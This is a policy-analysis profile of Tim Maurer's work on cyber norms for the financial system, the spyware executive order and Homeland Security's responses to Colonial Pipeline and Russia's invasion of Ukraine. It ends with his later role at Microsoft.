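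Rival states might agree for the same reason. An attack on a power grid mostly harms the target and perhaps its neighbors, while an attack on a major bank's records could also hurt the attacker. The authors pointed again to American restraint before the Iraq war. Russia's 2011 draft convention on information security included a duty to keep financial information systems running. China had worked to get its currency into the basket that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses for its reserve asset.

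The American example is the strongest because it was a decision not to attack. The others show only that Russia and China want a working financial system, which is weaker evidence of what they would do in a war.

Maurer and his colleagues wanted the promise to hold in wartime too, where the law offers little protection. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, argued that data is not an "object", which would leave it outside the ban on attacking civilian objects. The United States also treats things that sustain an enemy's war effort as military targets, which could include banks. Maurer and his colleagues suggested that Washington could keep that doctrine for the physical bank and still promise not to alter its data.

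They did not expect every state to keep the promise, since some, most obviously North Korea, have little stake in the world economy. But they argued that the states that did sign would be more united against violators and have a clearer basis for retaliation.

It's less clear what the promise would add for states that already hold back. Clarke's company had answered this concern in 2013 by saying that arms control often starts with promises not to do what nobody intended to do anyway. If that's true, signatures alone would be weak evidence of success.

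### What the G20 agreed to

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors had taken up the subject nine days before Carnegie published its white paper. In their *Communiqué* (2017), issued in Baden-Baden on March 18, they warned that malicious use of information technology could "endanger financial stability". They promised to make financial institutions more resilient and asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to take stock of existing rules and supervisory practices by October.

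This was a new subject for the finance ministers. The G20 Research Group (2017) counted two commitments on the digital economy among the 28 made at Baden-Baden, and none among the 29 made at the previous meeting in July 2016. Carnegie had been working on a proposal for the G20 to address financial cybersecurity, so it may have had some influence. But the Bangladesh theft had also alarmed finance officials, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

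The ministers had put obligations on banks and regulators but none on their own governments' hackers. Maurer and Steven Nyikos, a Carnegie research analyst, tried to fill that gap before the leaders met in July with *Toward A Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017). They asked for the pledge itself, a G20 working group on malicious technology and financial stability, and instructions to the Financial Stability Board to put the pledge into practice and report back.

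In their Hamburg declaration, the leaders of the G20 (2017) acknowledged the risk to financial stability and said they looked forward to the stock-take, but they did not adopt the pledge.

The proposal found supporters in Washington. In November 2018 Edward Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Jim Langevin, a Democrat, asked the Treasury and State Departments to seek a G20 statement condemning attacks on financial institutions. A financial industry council made the same request two weeks later. Maurer was still recommending such a statement in 2020.

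### The 2020 strategy for the financial system

Maurer's last big project at Carnegie was a plan for protecting the whole financial system. Maurer and Nelson consulted more than 200 people in government, regulation, industry and academia for *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats* (2020). The World Economic Forum became an official partner in February 2020, and Carnegie published the report that November.

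Maurer and his co-author, Arthur Nelson, thought the problem was mainly organizational. Most of the financial industry had the money and technical skill to protect itself, but it was unclear who was responsible for protecting the system. Financial supervisors worked on resilience, diplomats on norms, and security agencies on imposing consequences on attackers, often with little contact. The G7 had created one group on cybersecurity in finance and another on cyber norms in 2016, but the two had never met. When the Financial Stability Board compiled a glossary of cybersecurity terms in 2018, it left out "cyber attack" because the term seemed to belong to national security. Security agencies looked mostly for deaths and physical damage, but, as Maurer and Nelson wrote, "nothing explodes when a cyber attack hits the financial sector".

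This gap mattered because the attacks were getting more serious. North Korea alone had stolen about $2 billion from at least 38 countries in five years.

The report contains 32 recommendations and 44 supporting actions, intended for 2021 to 2024. The main ones were:

- Each G20 government should set up a process for protecting the financial system that brings its agencies together. The finance ministry and the central bank should lead it jointly, because finance ministers change often.
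- The G7 should open its financial cybersecurity group to more countries, such as Switzerland and Singapore.
- More countries should create emergency response teams for the financial sector, as Israel had done.
- Banks should store protected copies of essential data, and governments should run exercises that simulate the corruption of financial records.
- Governments should continue to hold back from attacking financial institutions, and should explain how they think international law applies to such attacks.

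Maurer and Nelson also wanted financial authorities to prepare for false information that could set off a panic. They included a summary of research by their colleague Jon Bateman on fake audio and video made with artificial intelligence. Bateman concluded that such fakes were unlikely to threaten the stability of healthy, mature economies, but could harm emerging markets, countries already in a financial crisis, and individual victims.

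The chapter on norms offered new evidence for the restraint that Maurer had described in 2017. A review of major incidents from 2011 to 2020 found no public data implicating a state in altering financial records, apart from North Korean attacks that wiped disks at institutions in South Korea and Chile. This supports the argument, but not strongly, because some cases may never have come to light if slow corruption is as hard to detect as Carnegie's project page suggests.

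Maurer and Nelson also criticized the UN norm on critical infrastructure. It covers only intentional damage, so it misses attacks that spread further than the attacker meant, as they thought WannaCry and NotPetya had done in 2017. The pledge Maurer had proposed to the G20 has a similar weakness, since it covers only intentional manipulation.

By then three governments had addressed the legal question. Britain in 2018 and Australia in 2019 said that cyber operations against the stability of another country's financial system would breach the ban on intervening in that country's affairs. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial effects as a use of force. These statements came after Maurer's proposal, but the passages quoted in the strategy don't link them to it.

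The diagnosis is more convincing than the plan. If the problem is that nobody is in charge, a list of 76 tasks for heads of state, regulators, banks, cloud companies and social media platforms risks repeating it. The authors proposed to address this through the joint process in each government, and much of the rest of the plan depended on governments setting one up.

There is little public sign that they did so because of the report. The IMF (2021) printed a summary in its magazine the following March, but Maurer and Nelson wrote it themselves. Erica Borghard (2021) cited their work in a policy brief for the G20's network of think tanks, but she was also at Carnegie. The European Commission proposed a law on the digital resilience of financial firms in September 2020, two months before the report came out.

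Carnegie made more progress with a set of practical guides to help financial institutions improve their security. It launched them in 2019 with partners including the IMF and SWIFT, the bank messaging network, and by late 2020 they were available in seven languages. Maurer left for the Department of Homeland Security in the first year of the strategy's four-year timetable.

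## What did he do in government, and what has he done since?

Maurer entered government through Joe Biden's transition team, where he worked on national security and foreign policy. In February 2021 CyberScoop reported, citing two unnamed sources, that he was joining the Department of Homeland Security as senior counselor for cybersecurity to the new secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas. Later biographies add "and emerging technology" to the title, but it isn't clear whether the job itself expanded.

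A senior counselor is a political appointee in the secretary's office who advises the secretary and gets the department's agencies to work together, but runs none of them. Coordination is difficult at Homeland Security because its agencies do such different work. The Secret Service investigates financial crime, the Coast Guard looks after ports, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipelines as well as airports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps companies protect theirs.

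The counselor's job is separate from that of the director of CISA, who has a staff and a budget and needs Senate approval. CyberScoop named three earlier counselors, Chris Krebs, Jeanette Manfra and Brandon Wales, who all also held senior posts at CISA. Wales was its acting director when Maurer arrived. CyberScoop expected Biden to nominate Robert Silvers for the permanent job, but Biden chose Jen Easterly, who took over in July 2021. CISA therefore had an acting director during the first big crisis of Maurer's time at the department.

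### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Colonial's pipeline runs from Texas to the New York area and carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide had entered the company's network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and had installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

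The hackers hit Colonial's business computers and, as far as anyone knows, never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself to keep the infection from spreading. It stayed shut for five days, and filling stations across the Southeast ran dry. Colonial paid the hackers about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered $2.3 million of it.

The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response. On May 11, the FBI and CISA, part of Homeland Security, published advice on DarkSide's methods. The next day Mayorkas gave one company a waiver from the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels, so it could bring in fuel by sea.

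Wales told a Senate committee that week that Colonial had not contacted CISA. The company had called the FBI, which brought CISA in, and Wales doubted that Colonial would have called his agency otherwise. Colonial was not required to notify CISA. TSA had been responsible for pipeline security for nearly two decades but had relied on voluntary guidelines, and government auditors found that its pipeline branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014.

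TSA changed this within three weeks. Its first security directive ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, keep a cybersecurity coordinator on call at all times, and compare their defenses with the official guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware. Operators complained that it prescribed measures meant for office computers to protect industrial equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote it to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. In November 2024 the agency proposed making such requirements permanent.

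Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government had ordered the attack, but that it bore some responsibility for dealing with hackers who lived in Russia. Maurer had made much the same argument in *Cyber Mercenaries* about criminals whom governments tolerate, though the gasoline shortage gave Biden reason enough to take this position without the book. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang, REvil, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the two governments stopped cooperating.

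There is little evidence of what Maurer himself did. According to his Carnegie biography, he "coordinated related departmental activities", including the response to Colonial. His page at Stanford, where he was a non-resident fellow, has the same wording, so the two count as one source. The claim is believable because coordination was his job and the response involved at least two of the department's agencies. It covers only the department's share of the work and doesn't imply that he wrote the pipeline rules, which TSA issued.

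### Preparing for Russia's invasion of Ukraine

According to the same biography, he coordinated preparations ahead of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Officials in Washington worried that Russia would respond to American sanctions by hacking American companies, or that a cyberattack on Ukraine would spread by accident, as NotPetya had in 2017.

CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency published an advisory on January 11 that described how Russian state hackers usually got into critical infrastructure and how operators could look for them. Days later, destructive software disguised as ransomware wiped computers in Ukraine. CISA told American organizations to check their defenses at once, and in February it began a campaign called Shields Up. The agency asked companies to report suspicious activity they would normally have ignored, test their backups, and practice running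 essential services by hand. Biden also made Homeland Security the lead agency for handling the crisis's domestic effects.

On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The damage spread, cutting off internet users elsewhere in Europe and the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. But no comparable attack on American infrastructure followed. The preparations may have helped, or Russia may have decided not to provoke the United States. It is hard to tell which from public evidence, and harder still to tell what difference Maurer made.

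### Technology and democracy at the White House

Maurer then joined the staff of the National Security Council as director for technology and democracy, a middle rank below senior director. Directors write papers, call meetings of the relevant agencies and try to get them to agree on a position. His work on Iran shows he was there by the autumn of 2022.

He co-chaired a working group on data governance and technology platforms under the Trade and Technology Council, a forum the United States and the European Union had set up in 2021. The EU had just passed the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but the United States had no such law. In May 2023 the two sides published shared principles on protecting children online and giving researchers access to platforms' data. European regulators could enforce rules on both subjects, while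 American officials could mostly only encourage companies to cooperate.

The Iran work was more concrete. In September 2022, protests broke out after a young woman named Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, and the government restricted the internet. American sanctions made this worse, because technology companies afraid of violating them kept useful services out of Iran. Within a week the Treasury broadened a standing exemption, known as a general license, to cover social media, video calls and the cloud services behind them. It also dropped the requirement that communications be "personal", which companies had found hard to verify.

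In a March 2023 fact sheet, the White House promised to extend the Iranian model to other countries under comprehensive sanctions and reported more than $17 million in American contributions to a fund for anti-censorship tools. A sanctions exemption lets a company offer a service but doesn't require it to, and it does little for people whose government has cut the connection altogether. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, heard speakers at that month's Summit for Democracy mention another remedy, smuggling Starlink satellite terminals into Iran.

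### The spyware order

The fact sheet accompanied the second Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments that Biden first held in 2021. It set out the "Advancing Technology for Democracy" agenda, which Maurer was responsible for, according to his biography. The most important item was an executive order on commercial spyware, which Biden signed on March 27, 2023. The White House said at the time that spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 American officials abroad.

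The order forbids federal agencies to make operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. An agency has to consider, for example, whether anyone has used the product against Americans, journalists or activists, and whether the vendor sells to governments that systematically repress their people. This gives companies that want to sell to the US government a reason to drop abusive customers.

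The order depends on what a vendor and its customers do, as Maurer's 2016 proposal on export controls did, so it avoids many of the problems that the 2015 draft rule ran into. The similarity may reflect his influence, but many officials worked on the order, and nothing public shows who contributed that idea.

Engler (2023) reported in *Eight Takeaways on Tech from the Summit for Democracy* that John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab called the order the first comprehensive action on spyware by any government. Scott-Railton also pointed out that it doesn't cover state and local governments. The order doesn't ban spyware in general. Agencies may still use products they judge safe, or their own tools, and the order has little influence on vendors that never hoped to sell to the federal government.

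The administration also tried to deal with the foreign market by signing a joint statement with ten other countries, promising to counter the misuse of spyware. It joined 21 governments in a voluntary code of conduct on giving human rights more weight in export licensing, something Maurer had argued for in 2014. Neither Italy, home of Hacking Team, nor Israel, home of the better-known vendor NSO Group, was among them.

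By March 2024, after Maurer had left, six more countries had joined the statement. They included Poland, which was investigating its own government's past use of spyware, and Ireland, where vendors had set up companies to move money through. On a White House press call, an unnamed official said the administration was adding members slowly so that the statement would not "whitewash reputations". The State Department had begun refusing visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, and the Treasury had imposed financial sanctions on several vendors and two individuals.

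A reporter on the call asked about Americans who sell exploits to spyware companies abroad. The official mentioned the Pall Mall Process, talks that Britain and France had started on the wider market in hacking tools, but announced no American measure. Exploits had also been the hardest part of the 2015 export rule.

### AI in the democracy agenda

AI was a smaller part of the agenda. The fact sheet listed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from the White House science office, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also cited an order directing federal agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. All three predated the summit. The new items were an online center to help organizations use the framework and a strategy for analyzing data without exposing personal information.

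The concern throughout the documents was people misusing AI, such as a government watching its citizens or an agency relying on a biased system. The documents don't discuss whether developers could lose control of a very capable model. That question was already public, since an open letter calling for a pause in training such models had appeared in the week before the summit.

Engler found that speakers at the summit did not treat AI as the most pressing issue. He agreed because he thought internet shutdowns and surveillance were then doing more harm to democracy. People there worried about facial recognition and about reports that Poland used an algorithm to assign politically sensitive court cases to particular judges. Engler was more critical of how little the summit offered on regulating platforms, the subject of Maurer's working group, but noted that the administration could do little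 without Congress.

### How much of it has lasted

Donald Trump has undone much of the agenda since returning to office in January 2025. On his first day he revoked the order on algorithmic discrimination. His administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which was to run the agenda's foreign aid programs, and tried to cancel the grant to the Open Technology Fund, which pays for anti-censorship tools. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments it chaired in 2023.

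US relations with Europe over online platforms have turned from cooperation to conflict. In December 2025 the State Department barred from entering the United States Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, and accused him of pressing American companies to censor speech.

The risk management framework fared better, perhaps because it was voluntary and businesses had begun to use it. Trump's July 2025 AI plan kept it but called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

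Trump did not revoke the spyware order in his first days back in office, but his administration has applied it with less caution. The order leaves agencies to judge the risk, so how much it restrains them depends on the White House. In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Maurer's old department, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware vendor founded in Israel. The Biden White House halted the work to check whether it complied with the order. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. ICE let the contract go ahead that August. In December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another vendor, including one of the two individuals it had listed in March 2024.

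### Microsoft

Maurer left the government in 2023 and returned to Carnegie as a senior fellow. He later joined Microsoft, though the date is not public. He has been listed there as senior director for global cybersecurity policy and as senior director for enterprise resilience and crisis management. The second title, which appears on the World Economic Forum's website, seems to be the newer one. The biography below it is outdated and still describes him as working at Carnegie on the financial system during the pandemic.

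The two jobs would be quite different. A policy director deals with governments. Microsoft says its resilience program ensures that its online services can recover quickly from unexpected events. A central office oversees continuity planning across the business, and a council of senior managers secures funding and holds each division to its plans. This work is closer to Maurer's 2020 strategy for the financial system, which included backups and exercises, than to his work on norms.

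He does not appear to have published an article or given testimony on AI and security under his own name between 2023 and 2026. His record on the subject consists of the responsibilities listed in his biography. Microsoft's positions are the company's and may not reflect his views.

Some of those positions are close to his old interests. Microsoft's *Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy* calls for international rules on state hacking and lists "cyber mercenaries" among the problems those rules should address. The company also wants to stop attackers from misusing AI, help defenders use it, and protect AI systems from attack. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, including the risk that it could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In March 2024, Microsoft and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, started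 a forum on military and security uses of AI, which UNIDIR describes in *RAISE*.

In June 2024 CISA ran a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government and industry rehearsed their response to an attack involving an AI system. CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector.

In October 2025 Microsoft urged governments to set cybersecurity requirements for the AI tools they buy, according to Beard (2025) in *Microsoft encourages governments to adopt cyber procurement requirements for AI tools*. The spyware order used the government's buying power in a similar way. But Microsoft sells AI and security products to governments, so it stands to gain from requirements that its products already meet.
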